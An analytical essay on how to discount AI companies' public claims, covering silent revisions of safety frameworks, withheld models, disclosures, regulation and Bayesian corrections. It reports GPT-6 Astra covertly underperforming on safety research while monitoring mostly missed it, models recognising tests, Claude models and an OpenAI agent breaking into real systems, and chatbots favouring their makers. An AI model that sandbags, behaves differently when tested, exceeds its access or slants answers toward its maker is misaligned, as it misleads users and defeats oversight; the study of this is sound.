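Safety frameworks are a better record than interviews because each version sets out what the company will do. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions to see what happened to each commitment.

The comparison covers 710 commitments, which range in strength from "must" to "may". Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each one, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as material only if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may", for example, was material. If a commitment became stricter in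 one way and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Under the strict standard, Zhu counted a change as silent unless a reader of that account would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. Under the lenient standard, the company only had to name the commitment or its type.

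| Type of material change | Number | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Newly added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The difference between 70% and 52% almost disappears under the lenient standard. Companies therefore alluded to weakened commitments about as often as to strengthened ones, but were less likely to say how they had changed. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI speeding up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x". It dropped the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta was more open, stating in its list of changes that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

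The table covers only eight of the 12 pairs, because xAI published no account of its four revisions. Across all 12, companies weakened, removed or moved 75% of the existing commitments that they materially changed. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening, slightly more than half of all the changes made the frameworks stricter, but a new commitment may not make up for the loss of an existing one. Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause scaling up its models whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. The second allowed it, in one such case, to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" instead, and Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention the change.

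Anthropic has also done more than its rivals to show its edits. It published marked-up copies of five revisions, and Zhu left those revisions out of the main figures because readers can see every change. It published no marked-up copy of its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard.

The exact percentages depend on difficult judgements. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had written the rules, settled the disputes. No second person coded the texts independently. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed, but their agreement on whether the company had announced the change fell below the usual standard for even tentative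 conclusions.

All seven companies already had AI products when they published their first frameworks, and the study has no comparison group of developers with nothing to sell, so it can't show that having customers caused the loosening. Competition is at least as plausible a cause. OpenAI's second version lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, and Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only if it has a clear lead. A startup with investors but no customers would feel the same pressure. Companies may also have learned that some early promises were impractical, though that wouldn't explain why they were less clear about changes that weakened their promises. Zhu doesn't infer a motive from the companies' silence about changes, and proposes a legal duty to list every one.

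### What companies report less often

Developers have also become less open about how they build and test their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 types of information, such as the sources of their training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six or fewer.

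Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the index assessed some companies for the first time and changed many of its criteria. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. The four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. This fits the view that selling keeps claims honest when buyers can demand answers before signing a contract. But four companies are a small group, and the scores partly reflect how much effort each company put into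 answering the researchers.

Developers' reports give even less detail on AI's effects on society. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) graded 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 later sources. They scored each from 0 (no mention) to 3 (detailed evaluation) on subjects including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison probably favors outsiders, because the researchers found outside work by searching for evaluations of these subjects, whereas a developer's report could score zero for leaving one out.

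Developers' average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for 11 models released three years later. Reporting on offensive and other sensitive content held up much better. People who worked at AI developers told the researchers that corporate customers worry about such content because it could damage their reputations. One said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

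These interviews suggest that customers influence which risks a company studies, but they don't show that a developer without customers would report more. Non-profit developers and companies both averaged 0.56 in their launch reports, perhaps because the non-profits had less money for testing.

### GPT-2 and the suspicion of a publicity stunt

Critics often say that AI companies' warnings are really advertisements. OpenAI faced this charge before it had a product to sell. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a version 8% of the full size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse on a large scale. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered withholding the model a smart precaution, while others considered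 it a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was more modest than a typical advertisement. It said that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, that it produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects, and that other researchers could build something similar. OpenAI also said it wasn't sure that withholding the model was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but the danger had not yet led to known harm. This is roughly what a sincere but cautious developer might have expected.

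When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it had no customers, but it needed investors. Less than four weeks later, it set up a company that could take their money, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars (OpenAI, 2019). According to TechCrunch, OpenAI had been discussing this for more than a year, so it knew while preparing the announcement that it might soon be raising funds. Critics can therefore point to a motive, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI acted on it.

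In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, paid access to its models, including GPT-3, the more powerful successor to GPT-2. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out the contrast with the company's earlier fear of misuse. But OpenAI kept the new model on its own computers, where it could cut off anyone who abused it. This also let it charge for every use, so the decision doesn't show whether caution or profit was the stronger motive.

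### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, were among those who signed the GPT-2 announcement. In April 2026, when it had billions of dollars in revenue, Anthropic also withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" in the model's test scores. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations, with up to $100 million in free usage, so that they could secure their systems first.

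Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Mashable that Anthropic had published a "marketing post with purposely vague language". Anthropic had said that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, but not how many of its reports were false alarms or how it compared with existing tools. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objected to a test that Anthropic had presented as an attack on the Firefox browser. Mythos attacked only the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, without some of the browser's usual defences, and it started from crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found. Anthropic had disclosed these conditions in its system card, so the claim was accurate for people who read them there.

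Outside testers soon confirmed much of what Anthropic had said. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates a person would need 20 hours to do this. But the simulated network had no defenders, so the test couldn't show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. Mythos also failed a second simulation.

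Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version passed both simulations a month later. By June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding new ones. Participating companies reported far more serious flaws than usual that spring, but they had also spent far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

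Anthropic's warning was therefore largely accurate, and the criticism was fair mainly where it concerned finding flaws. But an accurate warning can also be good advertising. *Against Credulous AI Hype* suggests that Mythos might not have been ready for release and that Anthropic was building excitement before selling shares. It criticises the podcast host Rob Wiblin for arguing that the decision was sincere because it was so expensive.

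Withholding the model may have cost Anthropic less than Wiblin supposed. The company released the improved Mythos 5 in June, about two months later, along with a public version called Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year. If an immediate release would have raised that by a fifth, the delay cost it about $1.1 billion in sales. Investors later valued the company at $1 trillion, so publicity that raised its value by little more than 0.1% would have offset the lost sales for shareholders.

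Precautions can also make it harder to check a company's claims. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model. These safeguards may well prevent misuse, but they make the public more dependent on Anthropic's own account of what the model can do.

### Admissions that make a product look worse

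If safety warnings are marketing, companies should mostly disclose dangers that make their models sound powerful. Some disclosures in 2026 fit this pattern. In September, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during four security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. A reader could take the break-ins as proof of skill as well as recklessness. However, staying silent would also have been risky, because the organisations might have discovered the break-ins themselves.

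Other admissions have less advertising value. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, Mythos considered the possibility that it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so publishing the figure gave readers a reason to doubt Anthropic's safety results.

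OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, is the clearest example. It describes how GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the people it was working for. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work would improve AI's capabilities, and about 10% when told it was safety research. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem, and the company couldn't find the exact cause. Few outsiders could have discovered this flaw on their own, and admitting it seems unlikely to help sales, since customers pay for a model that does its best.

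That report is evidence that companies with customers don't always hide their products' faults. It can't show how many faults they don't disclose, and companies can disclose faults late. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, but the government didn't learn of it until September. Fear of investors' lawsuits may also explain some of the openness, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn.

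### How chatbots describe their makers

Customers now also learn about AI companies by asking the companies' own chatbots. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven developers to discuss 206 negative news stories about those developers, using 25 differently worded requests. Other models graded how favourable each answer was, without knowing which model had written it. Finke and Casper adjusted for how positive each model was in general and how bad each story was.

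A favouritism score of 0 means that a company's models treat bad news about the company as they would bad news about any other. A score of 1 would mean that the models are entirely favourable about their own company and entirely unfavourable about the rest.

| Company | Favouritism |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Google, Meta, Alibaba | No clear effect |

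In one of the most extreme answers, Claude Opus 4.7 discussed a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and advised the user to keep subscribing. Most of the bias is too slight to notice in a single conversation, but it could influence opinion because so many people use these models.

Having a product to sell can't fully explain the bias, because all seven companies have products and three companies' models showed no clear bias in their maker's favour. A company might train a model to protect the company's reputation deliberately, or by accident, for example by using documents written by enthusiastic staff. Finke and Casper couldn't distinguish these causes, and they say a model might also develop the bias by itself. At all four companies whose models were biased, the newest model was the least biased. That could be real progress, or newer models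 may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

This bias could also affect research on safety claims. Zhu used Claude models to code revisions to safety frameworks, including Anthropic's. Finke and Casper found no favouritism when models graded anonymous answers, but safety frameworks name the companies that wrote them. Repeating Zhu's coding with human readers, or with models from several developers, would show whether Anthropic's revisions were coded more leniently.

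## How analysts can adjust for the incentive

Before discounting a company's claims, an analyst needs to know whether the audience has already discounted them, because doing it again would count the same bias twice. Some of the best evidence on how audiences adjust comes from stock markets, where researchers can see what investors do after hearing from someone with an incentive to give a flattering account.

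### Who already discounts

Analysts at brokerage firms rate shares from "strong buy" to "strong sell". The firms earn commissions when clients trade, and advice to buy interests more clients than advice to sell, which mostly concerns people who already own the shares. Some analysts also work for a bank that helped issue the shares, which gives them another reason to please the company. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) found that only 4.5% of recommendations were negative. A sensible investor would therefore treat "hold" as a hint to sell.

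Large investors discounted stock analysts' recommendations. Malmendier and Shanthikumar used trade size on the New York Stock Exchange to separate institutions from individuals. The published version, *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (2007), reports that large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They discounted recommendations even more when the analyst's bank had helped issue the shares. Small traders followed the advice literally, buying after both a "strong buy" and a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold".

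Small investors may not have known which analysts had a conflict of interest, but anyone could see that analysts hardly ever said "sell". Small investors paid no special attention to analysts whose firms never helped companies issue shares, although these analysts were easy to identify and the least biased. Trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading because an institution can split a large order, but that would tend to hide a difference between small investors and institutions rather than create one.

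Markets seem to discount companies' claims about AI over time unless their staffing supports them. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) studied 721 American public companies outside the technology industry between 2016 and 2024, comparing how much managers talked about their AI work on earnings calls with the share of their staff in AI jobs. Talk didn't predict hiring, even two years later, but share prices rose around the calls of companies that talked more. Over the next 180 trading days, only companies with more AI staff did better. Funds that specialise in AI gave little credit to companies that talked about AI without the staff to support it.

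Ju found that an investor could have profited from this early enthusiasm by buying shares in companies that understated their AI work and betting against those that overstated it. This strategy brought unusually high returns over the next one to two years. Professionals therefore discount AI talk, but too slowly to stop it from moving prices. Neither study focuses on AI developers, whose products investors can try for themselves.

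Telling people about a conflict of interest may not protect them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly, using suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if guessers didn't know about the incentive and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew subtracted about $6 from the advice instead of $3, but their guesses were still higher, at about $18 instead of $17.

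The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt freer to do so once they had given fair warning. They had no reputation to protect, so a company with long-term customers might exaggerate less. Still, an analyst who writes for the public should give readers a corrected estimate as well as a reminder that the company has something to sell.

### Putting the discount into odds

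Many readers discount by taking a fixed amount off whatever a company claims. It is better to ask how likely the company would have been to make the same claim if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, then gives the size of the correction:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The sales incentive raises the chance that a company would make a claim if it were false, and the risk of discovery lowers that chance. The table applies the formula to two claims that an analyst initially thinks are 30% likely to be true. The numbers are illustrative.

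| Type of claim | Chance of the claim if true | Chance if false | Belief after hearing it | Belief if the company stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast that nobody can check | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Claim that customers will test within days | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |

The boast raises belief by only 10 points because the company would probably have made it even without the ability. Silence is more informative, as with Grossman's unlabelled boxes, because a company with the ability would almost certainly have boasted about it.

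Researchers can occasionally measure these chances instead of guessing them. In Turner and colleagues' study of older antidepressants, journals reported positive results for 97% of the trials that the FDA considered positive and for 31% of the rest. A positive article was therefore 3.2 times as likely if the FDA considered the trial positive as if it didn't. A doctor who knew that the FDA considered about half of all the trials positive should have been 77% confident that it agreed with any given positive article.

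Nobody has a comparable count for AI companies' claims, so an analyst should try several values for the chance that a company would make the boast if it were false. If that chance could be anything from 40% to 80%, the analyst's belief in the boast after hearing it ranges from 50% down to 34%. An analyst who reports only the table's 40%, rather than this range, will seem more certain than the evidence allows.

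When a chief executive's interview, a launch post and a press release all make the same boast, they usually draw on the same information and serve the same interest, so analysts should count them as roughly one statement. That raises belief from 30% to about 40%. Applying the formula three times would raise it to 63%, which would be right only if the three sources were independent.

### Learning from past forecasts

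An analyst can judge a new forecast by how similar ones turned out. Flyvbjerg developed a method for this called reference-class forecasting, based on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster picks a group of similar finished projects, finds how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate accordingly.

The size of the increase depends on how much risk the client will accept. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI advised Britain's transport department to add 15% to the estimated cost of a road for a 50% chance of staying within budget, or 32% for an 80% chance.

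The UK Treasury's Green Book, the government's manual for judging spending proposals, tells officials to correct for optimism. Its supplementary guidance sets upper limits for the correction, based on a 2002 review of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

| Type of project | Most to add to capital cost | Most to add to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
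| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 54% |

Under this guidance, officials might plan for a two-year software project to take up to 37 months. They start from the upper limit and reduce the estimate as managers show that they have dealt with particular risks. Analysts could treat technology companies' claims the same way, discounting them heavily at first and less as the company supplies evidence. The guidance's percentages don't transfer well, because building a known kind of computer system is very different from inventing a new capability.

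For a dated forecast, the simplest correction is a delay multiplier:

adjusted wait = stated wait × (how long past forecasts took ÷ how long they were supposed to take)

Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of "powerful AI systems" implied a wait of 21 months, if we take its date as the end of 2026. Todd found that AI leaders' "six months" turned out to be six to 18, which implies multiplying the stated wait by between 1 and 3. Forecasts about self-driving cars imply different multipliers.

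| Record used | Multiplier | Adjusted date |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, fastest case | 1 | December 2026 |
| Google's 2012 forecast of self-driving cars | About 1.9 | About July 2028 |
| AI company leaders, slowest case | 3 | June 2030 |
| Musk's October 2015 forecast of full autonomy | At least 3.7 | September 2031 or later |

Musk's multiplier is a minimum because his forecast still hasn't come true. Leaving out unfulfilled forecasts would make the industry look more punctual than it was, especially since Agrawal and colleagues found that no company had met its date by September 2022. The multiplier also varies with the length of the forecast. Musk's January 2021 promise that a car would drive more reliably than a person within 11 months already has a multiplier of about 6.5, though he was no further from the goal than in 2015. For short forecasts, adding a fixed number of years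 may work better than multiplying.

Analysts should choose which track record to use based on what could cause the delay. The AI leaders' record suits forecasts about test scores or software, though it comes from a short period of unusually fast progress. The self-driving record is a better guide for AI that must work safely in hospitals or on roads, where rare failures matter and regulators have a say. Anthropic's forecast was about intellectual ability, so the AI leaders' record fits it better. If Anthropic had forecast that AI would be treating patients without a doctor, dates based on the self-driving record would be more realistic.

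### Reading a single statement

Comparing what the same person tells different audiences can help separate optimism from salesmanship. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) makes this comparison for stock analysts, who publish both recommendations and profit forecasts. Small investors respond mainly to the recommendations, while large investors pay closer attention to the forecasts. An analyst who is sincerely optimistic about a company should be optimistic in both. More than half of the analysts at some point paired an unusually positive recommendation with a less optimistic forecast, which suggests they were exaggerating for small investors.

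That habit tended to persist. An analyst who had done this for a stock had a 62% chance of doing it at the next opportunity, compared with 49% for one who hadn't. The method doesn't require knowing what anyone privately believes, so it could work for technology companies too. A researcher could compare the performance figures in a launch post with those in the system card, the share prospectus and the contracts that customers sign.

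Comparing what a developer tells different audiences only works if the statements concern the same thing. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model widely, but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Investors could welcome the wide release and governments could welcome the limits, but OpenAI didn't contradict itself, because the limits applied only to those hacking abilities.

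Statements against a company's interest deserve more weight, but its silence about faults is poor evidence that a product has none. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has an embarrassing fault. The company would admit a real fault only 30% of the time, but would announce one that didn't exist only 1% of the time. By the odds formula, an admission raises the analyst's estimate to 77%. Silence lowers it only to 7%, because the company would probably have kept quiet either way.

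Before comparing a test score with anything else, the analyst should also write down the score and the test set-up, including the model version, the tools it had, the number of attempts and any human help.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic has published some of its findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, in enough detail for others to examine. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that Anthropic researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic said that neither attack affected systems in use.

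*Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that the claimed attack on HAWK was much easier to check than the one on AES. Anyone could run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The attack on AES was a subtler speed-up, so experts had to study the argument.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gave outsiders nothing they could run to test its claims. The companies said their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

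The claim that the weaknesses exist is well supported. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices had announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti calls such a warning "quite rare". If an analyst had given the claim a 30% chance of being true before the announcement, and thought the government would confirm a real weakness 80% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, the analyst's estimate would rise to 94%. These numbers are also illustrative, but large changes to them would not alter the conclusion.

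Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called the discovery new and valid, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. But the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation shouldn't count as fully independent.

The reassurance that there is no immediate threat deserves less weight. The US agencies made the same assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so it may partly reflect what the companies told them. The companies and the government also had good reason to prevent a panic, even if the danger was serious.

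The actions of developers and governments are more informative than their reassurances. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch, but Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. These decisions suggest a serious problem that experts expect to have months or years to fix.

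Outsiders still don't know how bad the weaknesses are. The discoveries might only weaken the assumptions behind some standards, or might break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the competing guesses. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that both main kinds of public-key encryption on the web were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard that one widely used standard was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

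Published details can quickly correct such rumours. In November, people on social media falsely claimed that an AI had broken RSA encryption. Anthropic then published four papers on a different subject, and the next day Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, could report that they posed no immediate danger. Publishing the methods behind the secret discoveries might help attackers, so the companies had a good reason to withhold them.

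The claim in the December statement that makes the companies' products look best, about how much of the work the models did, is also the hardest to check. Governments confirmed the discoveries but not the models' share of the work. Without the methods, outsiders can't tell how closely researchers guided the models or how often the models failed. They also lack the dates needed to confirm that the two companies worked separately. The earlier attack on HAWK makes the claim plausible, but a customer shouldn't treat the governments' confirmation as an endorsement of the models.

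In their joint statement, the companies also left out a dispute in which they had a stake. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused this research at the NSA's request, and that the agency was considering strict rules for any further work. Anthropic had been waiting since October. In the statement, the companies defended such testing as "best practice" and cited a leading cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. Readers who knew about the pause could recognise this as an argument against the proposed restrictions.

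OpenAI's Sam Altman sounded more accommodating a day later. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. The two positions are compatible, but each on its own gives a different impression of OpenAI's view of the restrictions.

Analysts can't infer much from the details Anthropic and OpenAI left out here, although silence usually counts against a company. Both companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and they might have withheld the same details whether the results were spectacular or modest.

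### What it costs to discount too much

A company with a large sales incentive may still be right. Suppose an AI company warns a bank about a new method of attack. Preparing costs $4 million, and failing to prepare costs $10 million if the warning is true. The bank should prepare if it thinks the warning is more than 40% likely to be true.

Suppose a bank receives 100 warnings from AI companies. Preparing for each one costs $4 million, and ignoring one that turns out to be true costs $10 million. If 60 are true, preparing for all of them costs $400 million and ignoring them all costs $600 million. A bank that automatically halves its confidence in anything an AI company claims will give each warning a 30% chance of being true and ignore it, because the expected loss of $3 million is less than the cost of preparing. If only 30 are true, the same habit saves $100 million. Whether the discount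 helps depends on how accurate the companies' warnings have been, but a bank that discounts every company equally has no reason to check. An equal discount also gives companies no reward for being accurate.

Similar caution has led forecasters to underestimate. Todd writes that many of his early-2025 forecasts fell about halfway between the slower historical trend and the faster recent one, which turned out to be too low. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario he considers especially aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A reader who had halved that forecast because it seemed like obvious hype would have expected $19 billion, less than a third of the actual figure.

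How sure a listener needs to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose an analyst gives a company's claim about a coming AI capability a 40% chance of being true. A hospital that could spend $1 million now to avoid a $10 million loss should prepare, because it should act on any chance above 10%. A customer asked to pay $3,000 in advance for a feature that would be worth $5,000 should not pay, because they need to be at least 60% sure.

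## What regulators can demand of public claims

Regulators can make a company show its evidence for a claim, whereas listeners can only discount the claim. Regulators can also punish false claims, forbid some claims until the company has proved them, or require records that expose what the company left out.

| Remedy | How it works | Evidence that it changes claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
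| Punishing false claims | Lying costs more | Many cases, but little measurement of how other firms responded | Vague praise and well-hedged forecasts escape |
| Forbidding claims before proof | Firms can't profit from an untested claim | Weak, since drug companies under such a rule still leave out bad news | Someone must define proof |
| Requiring outside records | Omissions become visible | Far fewer positive results after trial registration | Some tests leave no trace |
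| Requiring disclosure and audits | Outsiders can compare words with conduct | Little for AI so far, but a strong experiment on pollution audits | Companies often choose and pay the auditor |

### Punishing false claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American regulator of advertising, expects a company to have evidence, called substantiation, before it makes a factual claim. A company that advertises "tests show" must have the tests. For other claims, the amount of evidence required depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do and how much testing would cost. The FTC can therefore win a case without proving that a product fails, if the company had no good reason to say it worked.

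DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of never testing whether the product's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025 the FTC challenged Workado's claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. In independent tests on general text, the detector was right 53% of the time. Both companies were small, and anyone with a set of sample documents could have checked Workado's figure.

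Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC has had much less power to recover customers' money. It also usually can't fine a company for a first deception unless the company broke a specific rule. One such rule already requires shops that take orders online to have a reasonable basis for the shipping dates they promise. If a shop expects a long delay, it must get the customer's consent or refund the money. The rule covers goods but not promised software features. If the FTC extended it to those features, a firm that had privately given up on a promised date could no longer keep customers' deposits by staying quiet.

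The FTC may not be eager to do so. In December 2025 it withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, because it considered the order too great a burden on innovation, though that case concerned fake reviews rather than claims about the product. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 President Trump left the FTC out when he listed agencies that could deal with the misuse of AI. The law on substantiation hasn't changed, but companies may reasonably expect fewer cases.

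Investors have a separate regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In March 2024 it brought cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for making claims about their use of AI that they couldn't support. One had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor", according to *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026). The two firms paid a total of $400,000. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought a more serious case against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers abroad made nearly all of them by hand.

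These penalties look small beside what a company can gain. If regulators catch one false claim in ten, a claim that brings in $5 million pays off unless the penalty exceeds $50 million. At that rate, Delphia's $225,000 share of the settlement would deter only false claims worth less than $22,500. Legal bills and a damaged reputation add to the cost, but nobody has measured whether other companies described their AI more accurately after these cases.

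Private lawsuits can cost far more. Weiner, who heads a law firm's securities litigation group, cites data showing 51 AI-related class actions by investors in five years, most of which alleged exaggeration. Many of the newer disputes concern whether a company's AI improves its profits rather than whether the AI exists. A lawsuit doesn't prove that the company exaggerated, and shareholders often sue after the share price falls, whatever the cause.

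### How forecasts escape

American courts distinguish puffery, or vague praise, from claims that someone could check. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a suit against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. The court held that calling the model a "fairly magical thing" was puffery, but let investors sue over the claim that the model had a "significant advantage" over models based on FICO, the usual American credit score. Innodata, a data company, has also argued that calling its platform "state-of-the-art" was puffery.

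The distinction between puffery and factual claims is sensible, because a court can't decide whether software is "magical." But it also rewards vagueness, since a company unsure of its figures is legally safer with a superlative than with a number, even though customers can check the number. Puffery does little harm if buyers ignore it, but if some believe it, the law protects the claims that are hardest to correct.

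The "safe harbour" in the 1995 law on securities suits gives forecasts further protection. Investors generally can't sue over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without those warnings, investors must still show that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Several appeals courts treat these two protections as alternatives, so good enough warnings can protect a forecast even if the speaker didn't believe it.

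Suppose a public company announces, "We expect our cars to drive without supervision by the end of next year," and lists technical and regulatory obstacles, while its engineers privately expect to need five years. Investors who lose money may have no case, because the company warned them in general terms about delays. If it had said that the cars could already drive without supervision, the safe harbour for forecasts wouldn't apply. The law is therefore stricter about present abilities, which customers can often check, than about forecasts, which they can't.

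The safe harbour covers only private suits under the securities laws, so it doesn't stop action by the SEC, the FTC or customers suing under consumer law. It also doesn't cover startups whose shares aren't publicly registered, or statements made in a company's initial public offering. Investors who buy in such an offering can recover losses caused by an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

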